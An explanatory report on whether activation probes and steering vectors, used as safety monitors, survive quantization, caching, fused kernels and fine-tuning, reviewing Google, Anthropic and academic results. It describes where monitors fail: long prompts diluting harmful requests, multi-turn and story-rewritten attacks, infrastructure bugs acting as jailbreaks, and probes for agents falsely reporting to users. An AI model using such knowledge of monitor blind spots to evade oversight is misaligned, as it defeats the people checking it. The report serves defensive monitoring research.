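# Do activation probes and steering vectors survive the optimizations used in production inference?

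## Probes, steering vectors and what a serving engine changes

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers have built two kinds of safety tools that use activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that estimates from the activations whether some property is present, such as a request for help with a weapon or a false statement in the model's answer. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a developer adds to the activations during generation to change what the model writes, for instance to make it refuse more often. Both need little extra computation because they use activations the model already computes.

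Researchers usually develop probes and steering vectors on a full-precision copy of a model, in flexible Python code that can stop at any layer. The copy that serves the public runs in a serving engine, a program designed to process as many requests as possible on each GPU, and its operator may also have stored the weights in fewer bits or swapped in a smaller model. Whether a probe or steering vector from the research copy still works there, and with what drawbacks, depends on which optimizations the operator uses and how each one works.

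### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers (32 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B). For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which is 4,096 numbers long in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Within a layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward block, or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. *VIAS* (2026), which proposes a way to steer a model on several values at once, explains that steering usually targets the residual stream because the model picks its next token from what the stream holds, so editing the stream changes the output.

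*ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) surveyed 20 published methods that read or change a model's internal state and found that most act just after a layer's MLP. A few instead need attention scores, the weights that set how much each token draws on each earlier token.

### Linear probes

A linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the residual-stream vector at some layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Take a toy stream of three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and a probe with w = (0.5, 1, 2) and b = −0.2. The score is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the threshold is 0.5, the probe flags this token. To obtain w and b, a researcher runs labelled examples through the model, records h at the chosen layer and fits a classifier, commonly a logistic regression. At a width of 4,096,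 scoring a token takes about four thousand multiplications, against several billion for the model's own pass over it.

A probe's quality is usually measured by its AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose three harmful texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful text scores higher in 10 of the 12 harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1.

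An operator, however, has to pick one threshold. With no tolerance for false alarms it must lie above 0.7, and the probe then catches one harmful text in three. An operator who accepts a false alarm on one harmless text in four can lower the threshold to 0.35 and catch all three. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the name for this figure, and it can look much worse than the AUC. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, replayed transcripts of AI agents through the open model GLM-4.7-Flash and trained a logistic-regression probe to spot runs in which the agent had reported something false to its user. They scored each run by its highest-scoring token. On 37 such runs and 295 others the AUC was 0.979. With the threshold set for false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught 18.9% of the false reporters. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% all of them. (With 37 positives,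 one run more or less moves these figures by almost three points.)

AUC has another limitation that matters for modified models, which is that it depends only on the order of the scores. If a change to the model added 0.3 to every score in the toy example, the AUC would still be 0.83, but all four harmless texts would be above the threshold of 0.35 instead of just one. A probe can therefore keep its AUC on an optimized model and still raise many false alarms until someone sets a new threshold.

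### Steering vectors

The commonest recipe for a steering vector is the difference of means. A researcher collects activations on examples that show a behaviour and on examples that do not, averages each set, and subtracts. If the toy activations with the behaviour are (3, 1) and (5, 1), their mean is (4, 1). If those without it are (1, 1) and (1, 3), their mean is (1, 2). The steering vector is v = (3, −1). During generation, the update is

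h ← h + αv

so with strength α = 0.5 a state of (2, 2) becomes (3.5, 1.5). In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) a forward hook performs this update. A hook is a piece of code that the software framework runs whenever the computation reaches a chosen point, and researchers use hooks for probes too.

Steering strength has a usable range. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered summaries written by thirteen models for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability, at strengths from −5 to 5. The text got substantially worse at strengths above 2 or below −2. The summaries began to include invented facts that suited the steering direction, and with still stronger steering they repeated words associated with it. An optimization could therefore shift the usable range of strengths even if it left the direction intact.

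The same α can also produce a large relative change in one model and a small one in another. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, measured the average length of the residual-stream vector at the layer they steered and found 9.4 in Llama-3.1-8B, 267.1 in Qwen2.5-7B and 403.3 in Gemma-2-9B. An added vector of length 5 is therefore more than half that average length in Llama but less than 2% of it in the other two.

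Researchers compare two steering vectors, such as one from the original model and one from a compressed copy, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For example, the vectors (3, −1) and (2.8, −1.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.999. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it can't be used to check whether the old α is still right.

Some methods both read and write activations. Blum and colleagues implement one that compares the activations at layer 12 with a stored "condition" vector and adds a refusal vector at later layers only if the match is close enough. For such methods, the engine has to deliver the reading before computation reaches the layers to be changed.

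### One request through a serving engine

vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source engines. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how vLLM handles a request. The engine splits the prompt into tokens and puts the request in a waiting queue. At every step, a scheduler then decides which requests to advance.

A request starts with prefill, which processes all the prompt tokens in parallel and produces the first output token. Decode then runs one pass for each further token. During both phases, each attention layer writes a key vector and a value vector for each token into the key-value cache, as the survey *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes. Later tokens need these vectors, and the cache avoids recomputing them. vLLM allocates cache space in blocks of 16 tokens, so a 17-token prompt occupies two blocks. When the model emits its end token or the request reaches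 its length limit, vLLM returns the blocks to the pool.

The cache is large. Llama-3.1-8B stores a key and a value for each of 8 heads in each of 32 layers. Each key or value is 128 numbers long at 2 bytes per number, so the cache takes 128 KiB per token. Anwar and Keshvadi (2026), in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture*, calculate that an NVIDIA L4, a GPU with 24 GB of memory, can hold at most 15 requests with 4,096-token prompts at once, because the weights take about 16 GB and the cache for each prompt takes 512 MiB. Decode speed also depends more on memory than on arithmetic, because every step has to read all the weights and the cached state to produce one token per request.

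Engines spread that overhead across many requests by advancing them together in one pass. With continuous batching, the engine assembles a new batch at every step, so a request can join or leave without waiting for the others. vLLM lays the tokens of all the requests end to end in one sequence and uses position indices and attention masks to keep each request from attending to the others. A probe in such an engine receives a table with one row per token, drawn from many users, and the code running it needs the engine's records to match each row to its request. A steering vector meant for one user must be applied only to that user's rows.

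An engine can split a long prompt's prefill into chunks (2,048 tokens in Anwar and Keshvadi's tests) and spread them over several steps so that other requests aren't held up. A probe that averages over the whole prompt then has to carry a running total from one step to the next. The probe's own code must keep this total, because the engine's cache stores keys and values but not the residual-stream vectors, which are temporary. vLLM gathers only the last token's vector in each sequence to compute the next-token probabilities.

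### Quantization, with a rounding example

Quantization means storing a model's weights, and sometimes its activations or key-value cache, in fewer bits. Unquantized models normally use 16 bits per number. INT8 and FP8 use eight, and INT4 and NF4 use four. INT8 and INT4 space their representable values evenly, while FP8 and NF4 place more of them near zero. W8A8 means 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations, and W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations.

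The simplest method is to round each number to the nearest level. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines the spacing between levels as the largest absolute value in the group divided by 2^(N−1) − 1, where N is the number of bits. At 4 bits the divisor is 7, which allows 15 levels, from −7 to 7 steps. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, the step is 0.1, and a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. If the group also contains an outlier of 7.0, the step grows to 1.0, and most of the other weights, including the 0.34, become 0 because their absolute values are below 0.5.

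Practical methods differ mainly in how they limit this damage:

- GPTQ rounds one column of weights at a time and, as Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, explain, adjusts the columns still to come so that they offset the error in the layer's output.
- AWQ looks at the activations to find the roughly 1% of weight channels that matter most and scales these up before rounding, which makes their relative error smaller.
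- SmoothQuant, for formats that round activations as well, divides the activation channels that contain outliers by a constant and multiplies the matching weights by the same constant, so that the product stays the same.
- NF4 places its 16 levels where normally distributed weights are densest and gives every block of 64 weights its own scale, so that an outlier spoils only its own block.

The differences in accuracy can be large. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) rounded the model OPT-6.7B to 3 bits and measured its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Perplexity rose from 10.86 to 23.54 with plain rounding, but only to 11.92 when they doubled the important channels first. The popular library bitsandbytes has another safeguard in its 8-bit mode, which leaves the few outlier columns in 16 bits (*Towards Green AI*, 2026).

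With these formats, the residual stream generally keeps its shape and precision, so a probe's code runs as before, although the activation values change. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023), which introduced NF4, converts the stored weights back to 16-bit numbers before each multiplication. SmoothQuant multiplies in 8 bits but keeps lighter operations, such as normalization, in 16.

It is less clear how far the activations have moved along the direction that a probe or steering vector uses, since these methods were designed for a different goal. GPTQ minimizes the squared change in each layer's output, summed over all directions. Bhandari and Wade point out that protecting what a model needs for accurate prediction does not necessarily protect the directions used for steering, and this also applies to the directions used by probes.

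If rounding shifts h by an error e, the probe's score shifts by w·e, which is at most the length of e when w has length 1. If e points in a random direction in a stream of 4,096 numbers, the shift is typically only about 1/64 of that length, because 64 is the square root of 4,096. Random error should therefore do little harm. An error that pushes every text the same way along w isn't reduced like this, and it would move all the scores together, so the original threshold would no longer be in the right place. Probes whose positive and negative examples lie close together are most at risk. Measurements on real quantized models are needed to tell which kind of error they have.

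### The other optimizations

Distillation trains a small student model to imitate the outputs of a larger teacher, and the operator then serves the student. The student has its own layers and often a narrower residual stream, in which case the teacher's w has too many entries to use. Training the student to match outputs does not require it to represent a property in the same direction as the teacher.

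In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large target model checks them all in one pass. The engine discards the first token the target rejects and every draft token after it. The speed-up depends on the acceptance rate, which is the share of draft tokens that the target accepts. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rejection rule keeps the output distribution identical to the target model's, however poor the draft.

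Prefix caching reuses the key-value cache of a shared opening, such as a system prompt, across requests. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* calls it "almost a free lunch" and says that it does not change outputs and that OpenAI and Anthropic are among those using it. If 90% of each prompt is a common prefix, Anwar and Keshvadi's limit of 15 simultaneous requests rises to 139. But the engine skips the forward pass for the reused tokens, so it does not compute the activations that a probe would have read from them.

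A fused kernel is a single GPU program that performs several operations in a row without writing the intermediate results to main memory. The best-known example is FlashAttention, which computes attention in small tiles on the chip. The attention scores exist only briefly on the chip, as Blum and colleagues explain, so a monitor that needs them cannot read them.

CUDA graphs reduce a different delay, the time the CPU spends launching each GPU operation separately in eager mode. A CUDA graph records the whole sequence of operations once and replays it, with tensor shapes and memory addresses fixed in advance. Decode is easier to record than prefill because each request normally contributes one token, so only the number of requests varies, while prefill batches vary in more ways. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026), a report from the team behind that engine, found that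 graphs made prefill on gpt-oss-120b run 1.70 to 1.93 times as fast as in eager mode, depending on how much of the pass the graph covered. It also warns that "ordinary Python does not execute inside" the graph, so ordinary hooks, which are Python code, do not run there.

### What each optimization changes

For someone who wants to monitor or steer a model, it is useful to sort these techniques by what they do to the activations.

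| What changes | Optimization | What a probe or steering vector meets |
|---|---|---|
| The weights or the numerics | Quantization | The same layers and width, with somewhat different values |
| The model | Distillation | Another network, perhaps with another width and depth |
| Which passes run | Speculative decoding, prefix caching | The original model's values, but also for drafted tokens that never reach the user, and not for cached ones |
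| Whether outside code can reach the values | Fused kernels, CUDA graphs | Essentially the original values, hidden or hard to get at |

These categories overlap somewhat. A fused kernel may add numbers in a different order and so change the last digits of the result, and a production system normally uses several of these techniques together.

Two questions apply to each case. The first is survival, meaning whether the signal or the intervention still works on the optimized model. The strictest test for a probe is to freeze it, which means training it on the original model and applying it to the optimized one without changing anything, including the threshold. For steering, it matters whether a vector is transferred (computed at full precision and used on the quantized model) or refitted (computed again on the quantized model). Success with a refitted vector shows that the model can still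 be steered, but not that the original vector would have worked.

The other question is whether the engine can expose the activations, or accept a change to them, without losing the speed gained from the optimization. Operators measure the overhead in inter-token latency (the time between successive output tokens), total throughput and memory. A single probe adds negligible computation, but storing activations can take significant memory. One layer's residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B takes 8 KiB per token at 16 bits, so keeping it for a 4,096-token prompt takes 32 MiB. Keeping all 32 layers would take 1 GiB, twice the size of the prompt's entire key-value cache.

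## What Google and Anthropic have published about probes on live traffic

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both run activation probes on their commercial models, and in January 2026 both published papers describing how they built them. So at least two production inference engines can supply activations to probes with overhead their operators accept. The papers report accuracy and compute overhead in detail but include very little about the serving software, which limits what outsiders can conclude about how probes perform with quantized models, cached prompts and other inference optimizations.

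### The economic case for probes

The usual alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads the conversation and judges it. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) compared the two on "high-stakes" conversations, where the text suggests that the model's answer could lead to significant harm. The researchers used examples written by GPT-4o to train probes on layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, then tested them on six outside datasets, including medical records, mental-health posts and tool use.

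McKenzie and colleagues' best probes had a mean AUC above 0.91 on the outside data, about level with monitor models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best language-model monitor. Half the test cases were high-stakes, a larger share than in real traffic. If one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, the best probe would correctly flag 430 conversations in a million and wrongly flag about 10,000. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither kind of monitor should act alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, and that probes make more sense as a first filter.

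The paper's best-known claim, that probes save six orders of magnitude of compute, comes from counting arithmetic operations. A monitor model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads, which is 16 billion for Llama-3.1-8B. The probe reads Llama-3.3-70B's residual stream, which is 8,192 numbers wide, so it needs 2 × 8,192, or about 16,000, operations per token, about a millionth as many.

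That count excludes the computation needed to produce the activations. McKenzie and colleagues explicitly assume that the monitored model is running anyway, so obtaining its activations takes no extra computation. In their experiments, they computed activations separately on a machine with two H100 GPUs and kept them in cloud storage. An operator whose engine can't release the activations would similarly have to run each conversation through the first 31 layers a second time. That would take roughly 31/80 of the model's 140 billion operations per token, or 54 billion, which is more than three times as many as the 8B monitor uses.

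Even in an engine that releases activations, the number of operations is a poor measure of a probe's overhead. Like decoding, a probe is limited more by memory than by arithmetic, since at 16 bits per number it does only about one operation for every byte of activation it reads. The overhead depends on how the data gets from the model to the probe, and whether the engine has to slow down for the transfer.

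### Google's probes for cyber misuse

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because such prompts closely resemble defensive security work and somewhat resemble ordinary coding. The probes read the residual stream at a layer halfway through the model and classify only the user's input, not the model's reply.

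A probe of this kind produces a value for every token and has to combine these into one score for the prompt. The designs differ mainly in how they do that:

- The mean linear probe averages the token scores.
- The attention probe takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the activations. If y is a token's activation after a small neural network has transformed it, the token's value is v·y and its weight is proportional to exp(q·y), where training sets both v and q.
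- MultiMax drops the weights and takes the single highest token value. It does this for several vectors v and adds up the results.
- The "max of rolling means" attention probe computes the weighted average inside every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest.

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones. They built the long attacks by placing a harmful request before, after or between large amounts of harmless code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. The results below are percentages. The last column is a weighted average over all nine test sets, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

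| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 5.35 |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.64 |
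| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.04 |

The mean and attention probes miss nearly all the long attacks because the harmless tokens dilute the signal. Suppose that in an attention probe, one harmful token has q·y = 5 and every harmless token has q·y = 0. The harmful token has a weight of e⁵, or about 148, and each harmless token has a weight of 1. The harmful token therefore has 60% of the total weight (148/247) in a prompt of 100 tokens, but 0.15% in a prompt of 100,000.

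Taking a maximum removes the dilution, but now every harmless token gets a chance to set off the alarm, and a long prompt has a great many of them. One larger MultiMax probe missed no long attacks and flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The rolling window is a compromise, since one odd token has to share its window with nine others and text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute it. (Its false-alarm rate of 1.2% on long prompts is about ten prompts out of 812, so it is a rough figure.)

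Training on long prompts also works, but it was 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. Kramár and colleagues also searched about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The search produced variants of MultiMax, the best of which had an error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from the rolling-window probe's.

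Whether probes beat language models here depends on the weight given to missed attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest error in the table, but when the researchers cut that weight to a fifth, the rolling-window probe had a lower error than Flash, 0.88% against 1.32%. The error bars are wide, but the difference in cost is much clearer, since the probes are more than 10,000 times cheaper to run. Both kinds of monitor miss many attacks. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of those that another model had rewritten as a story, and Flash missed 14% and 21%.

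All these failures came from changing the input while the model stayed the same. Short prompts therefore aren't enough to test a probe on an optimized model. A small change in the activations that is harmless over 100 tokens could matter when the probe takes a maximum over a million tokens.

One result in the paper bears directly on serving. An attention probe seems to need the whole prompt at once, but Kramár and colleagues show that it can run token by token with two stored numbers per head, the average so far (A) and the total weight so far (Z). When a token with weight u and value x arrives, the update is

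Z ← Z + u, then A ← A + (u/Z)(x − A)

If the running weighted average A is 0.2 and the total weight Z is 30, a token with weight 10 and value 1 raises Z to 40 and A to 0.2 + (10/40) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4. The engine can then discard that token's activation, which makes it practical to monitor a prompt that the engine processes in chunks. The rolling-window version also has to store the scores of the last ten tokens.

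Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade that combines a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and otherwise sends it to Flash to decide. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

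Kramár and colleagues write that their findings "directly informed" the deployment of cyber-misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. They don't say which probe design Google deployed, which Gemini models use it, how much traffic it flags or what happens after a flag. The error rates above come from offline tests on stored prompts, some from real traffic.

### Anthropic's probe cascade

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers were separate language models that screened Claude's inputs and outputs, mainly for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they increased compute by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. In a 2025 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic had already reported that a monitor built on Claude's activations, which added only one layer's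 worth of compute, could slightly outperform a separate classifier that increased compute by about 25%.

The current design is the subject of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads both sides of the conversation. The final score is

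0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

and the system refuses if this is too high. Because the probe only escalates and doesn't refuse by itself, it can afford many more false alarms than a monitor that acts alone.

The expected compute per exchange is the probe's compute plus the flag rate times the classifier's compute. Before they used probes, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade whose first stage was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the Haiku classifier, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If one run of the Haiku classifier is one unit, the cascade used 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units per exchange. The first stage accounted for 77% of that, so reducing its compute offered the largest potential saving.

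A linear probe needs almost no compute as the first stage, even if it reads every layer. On Gemma 3 27B, with 62 layers and a width of 5,376, the probe takes about 670,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a pass through Gemma 3 4B. In the production test the probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, so the cascade used about 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055 units of compute. This is an eighth of what the earlier cascade used, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. They also report a 40-fold reduction compared with one language-model classifier that reads everything, but much of that came from newer classifier models and a better inference pipeline.

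Anthropic estimates that applying the system to Claude Opus 4.0's traffic would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to a model that needs less compute.

The refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5's production traffic in December 2025, in which the system scored real requests but its verdicts didn't affect users. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would escalate 55,000 and the system would refuse 500, so the second stage clears more than 99% of the exchanges it receives. Anthropic compares the 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%. The paper's comparison is less favorable, because the rate was 0.073% for Anthropic's later implementation of the old design and 0.036% for the cascade without a probe. The probe did clearly reduce the compute required.

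The system was also robust. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, testers found one serious weakness and no method that worked on all the test questions. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, which helps explain why combining their scores works better than using either alone.

Unlike Google's probe, Anthropic's reads every layer. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, probes that read fewer layers did worse. A linear score is a sum with one term per layer, so an engine could add each term as its layer finishes instead of storing activations from all the layers. Cunningham and colleagues don't describe how their engine computes the score. They report that the probe averages its scores over 16 tokens in training, so that one stray token doesn't get an exchange flagged, and uses an exponential moving average in production, which requires storing only one number per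 conversation.

The design is also sensitive to shifts in the probe's scores, which affect both the decision to escalate and the final verdict. If an optimization raised all the scores enough to double the escalation rate to 11%, the classifier would cost twice as much to run, and the operator would probably notice. Lower scores would save money but let harmful exchanges through without the classifier checking them.

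Anthropic has since extended the approach to cyber misuse. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a probe that screens all of Fable 5.1's traffic and escalates anything that looks cyber-related to a trained language-model classifier. The probe and classifier results are combined to decide which requests to flag. On most interfaces, flagged requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

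In June 2026, Anthropic said in the original system card for Claude Fable 5 that it would invisibly limit the model's help with developing frontier language models. Willison (2026) quotes the passage, which lists "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" as possible methods. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours after strong criticism. The revised *System Card* (2026) describes a fallback to an Opus model instead. The quoted passage doesn't show that steering vectors ever ran on live traffic, and it gives no measurements.

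### What the companies disclose about serving

The two papers contain the following about the optimizations this report covers.

| | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision of the served model | Nothing | Nothing |
| Prompt or prefix caching | Nothing | Only that caching makes it affordable for a classifier to keep rereading the conversation |
| Speculative decoding | Nothing | Nothing |
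| Source of the probe's training activations | TPU machines computed them and wrote them to disk | The training program recomputed them as it went |
| Whether that software matched the serving engine | Nothing | Nothing |

The system card for Fable 5.1 doesn't fill these gaps in its description of the cyber safeguards.

The last row matters most for whether probes survive production optimizations. The probes' success would be evidence that frozen probes survive quantization only if the served models are quantized and the companies trained the probes on activations from a more precise copy. Neither paper establishes whether either condition holds.

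The companies give conflicting advice on handling activations during training. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving them to disk, which made it much faster to try out new designs. Cunningham and colleagues found that moving them out of the accelerator's memory took far longer than recomputing them. Kramár and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of layers, since their probe uses one and Anthropic's uses all of them. Live monitoring doesn't require saving activations in bulk, but the contrast shows that using activations the model has already computed can add substantial overhead once they have to leave the chip.

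Cunningham and colleagues also report that bugs in their infrastructure sometimes worked as jailbreaks, letting users get around the safeguards even though the classifiers were sound. They recommend end-to-end tests to check that different implementations and deployment environments behave consistently. They don't describe the bugs, so it is unclear whether any involved a mismatch between the activations a probe was trained on and the ones it received in production.

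## Frozen probes re-tested on quantized and fine-tuned models

Google's and Anthropic's papers leave open whether frozen probes survive a change to the model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested this by modifying open models in ways that operators commonly do. Quantization did little harm to the probes, but fine-tuning (further training on new data) often made them much worse.

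### Duan's benchmark

Duan trained four kinds of probe on each of two small instruction-tuned models, one of them Qwen2.5-7B. The first detects harmful content, and the second detects whether the model refuses or complies. The third, a privacy probe, separates texts that contain concrete personal data from otherwise matched texts that don't. The fourth is trained to detect high-stakes situations, but its examples are synthetic, and Duan treats its results only as a diagnostic.

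Five of the twelve modifications were forms of quantization, including NF4, GPTQ, AWQ and a SmoothQuant-style W8A8 format. The other seven used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap way to fine-tune. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes

y = Wx + BAx

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W has 16.8 million entries, while an adapter of rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices) has 131,000. An engine can compute BAx separately at run time, or the operator can merge the adapter beforehand by replacing W with W + BA. QLoRA trains the same kind of adapter on top of weights already stored in NF4.

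Duan tested each probe at six layers with five random seeds. Each combination of model, probe, modification, layer and seed is one "cell". The GPTQ, AWQ and W8A8 versions existed only for Qwen, which left 2,520 cells instead of 2,880. Duan decided in advance to count a drop in AUC of 0.05 or more as large and an AUC below 0.70 as a failure.

| | Quantization | LoRA, merged LoRA and QLoRA |
|---|---|---|
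| Cells | 840 | 1,680 |
| Cells with a large drop | 0.8–3.3%, depending on the type | 43–54%, depending on the type |
| Failures | 0 | 13.75% |

The median change in AUC under quantization was between −0.002 and −0.006.

If the scores of positive and negative examples follow normal distributions with the same spread, a probe with an AUC of 0.95 catches 50% of positives at a 1% false-alarm rate. If the operator resets the threshold to keep that rate, the probe catches 47% after its AUC falls by 0.006 and 30% after it falls by 0.05, which only just counts as large by Duan's standard. At an AUC of 0.70, it catches 6%. The typical loss from quantization is therefore small even at a strict threshold, but some drops that Duan doesn't count as large would matter in practice.

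Large drops were much more common for the privacy probe (57% of its cells) than for the refusal probe (8%). The privacy probe degraded most under privacy training, which targets the behavior it monitors. The refusal probe stayed comparatively stable under safety training, even though that training changes when a model refuses.

An adapter can be served by computing BAx at run time or by merging BA into W. Both methods give the same result apart from rounding, but they take different paths through the serving software. Large drops in probe performance were common with both, so the drops come from what the adapter has learned rather than how the engine applies it.

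Chance differences between training runs don't explain the results either. When Duan trained adapters with three different seeds, the median change in AUC varied by at most 0.024. In another check, on 12 cells, a probe on the model's response lost 0.082 of AUC, while a probe on the prompt lost 0.030. The sample is small, but it suggests that testing only on prompts could underestimate the damage to a monitor that also covers the model's responses, as Anthropic's does.

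### Why most quantization error misses the probe

Random error usually changes a probe's score only slightly because it spreads over every dimension of the residual stream. If an error has length 5 in 4,096 dimensions, its squared components sum to 25 and average 25/4,096, so the score of a unit-length probe typically moves by 5/64, or about 0.08. If the same error points entirely along the probe's direction w, the score moves by 5.

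Quantization errors are fairly large. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B to NVFP4, a 4-bit format, and ran the original and rounded models on the same text. By the last layer, the difference between the two residual streams was roughly 15% to 25% of the stream's length. In Llama-3.1-8B, where Bhandari and Wade measured an average length of 9.4, a 25% error would have length 2.35. If it pointed in a random direction, it would change a unit-length probe's score by only about 0.04. Probes therefore seem to survive quantization because most of the change in activations is perpendicular to the probe's direction.

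The error would be larger still if it simply accumulated from layer to layer. If a layer inherits an error Δh and adds an error Δu, the squared length of the total grows by

‖Δu‖² + 2 Δh·Δu

When the new error is perpendicular to the old one, the second term is zero. For example, an old error of length 3 and a new error of length 2 give a total of √13, or about 3.6. If the new error points partly against the old one, so that Δh·Δu = −2, the total stays at 3. Chen and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in trained models. Over the first 48 of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers, it offset half of the growth that new errors would otherwise have caused. A randomly initialized version of the model, with almost the same rounding error in its weights, ended up with an error 5.5 times as long. Removing the cancellation in layers 17 to 48 of the trained model nearly tripled its final relative error.

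Part of the robustness to quantization comes from the trained model itself. Duan attributes the robustness to quantization methods being designed to preserve what the model computes, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change it. That is true of GPTQ and AWQ, but Chen and colleagues rounded the weights directly, without any correction, and average accuracy on six benchmarks still fell by only 0.43 percentage points.

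### When the error isn't random

Quantization error can also have a consistent direction. *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*, a 2019 paper on image networks, gives the basic calculation.

If rounding changes a layer's weights by ε, the layer's output for an input x changes by εx, so the average output shifts by ε times the average input. For example, if rounding changes two weights by 0.04 and −0.02, and their inputs average 5 and 1, the output rises by 0.18 on average. Inputs that always have the same sign shift the output in the same direction for nearly every text. An operator can remove the average shift by subtracting it from the layer's constant term, but only some quantization methods include this step.

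Rounding activations to 4 bits causes another kind of structured error. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, found that the real rounding error damaged a model's ability to retrieve information from its context far more than random noise of the same size did, because one outlier can cause all the small values in the same vector to round to zero. The error behaved much more like random noise after the researchers multiplied the activations by a matrix that spreads outliers over all the coordinates. The random-error argument is therefore weakest for formats with 4-bit activations and large outliers. Duan's W8A8 format has a much finer step, with 127 levels on each side of zero instead of 7.

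Fine-tuning is more likely to move activations in a consistent direction. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, a 2025 study of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, measured the average difference between each model's activations and those of the original on the first five tokens of web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data. Adding this difference to the activations as a steering vector made the models write text that resembled their fine-tuning data. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice responded to a request for a joke by promoting high-growth stocks. Mixing ordinary pretraining data into the fine-tuning set removed most of this difference in activations.

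But a shift that is the same for every text can't explain the drops Duan measured, because it leaves the AUC unchanged. For the AUC to fall, positive and negative examples have to move differently along w, or their scores have to spread out more. Duan attributes the drops to fine-tuning rotating the model's internal coordinates, so that the old w no longer points in the right direction.

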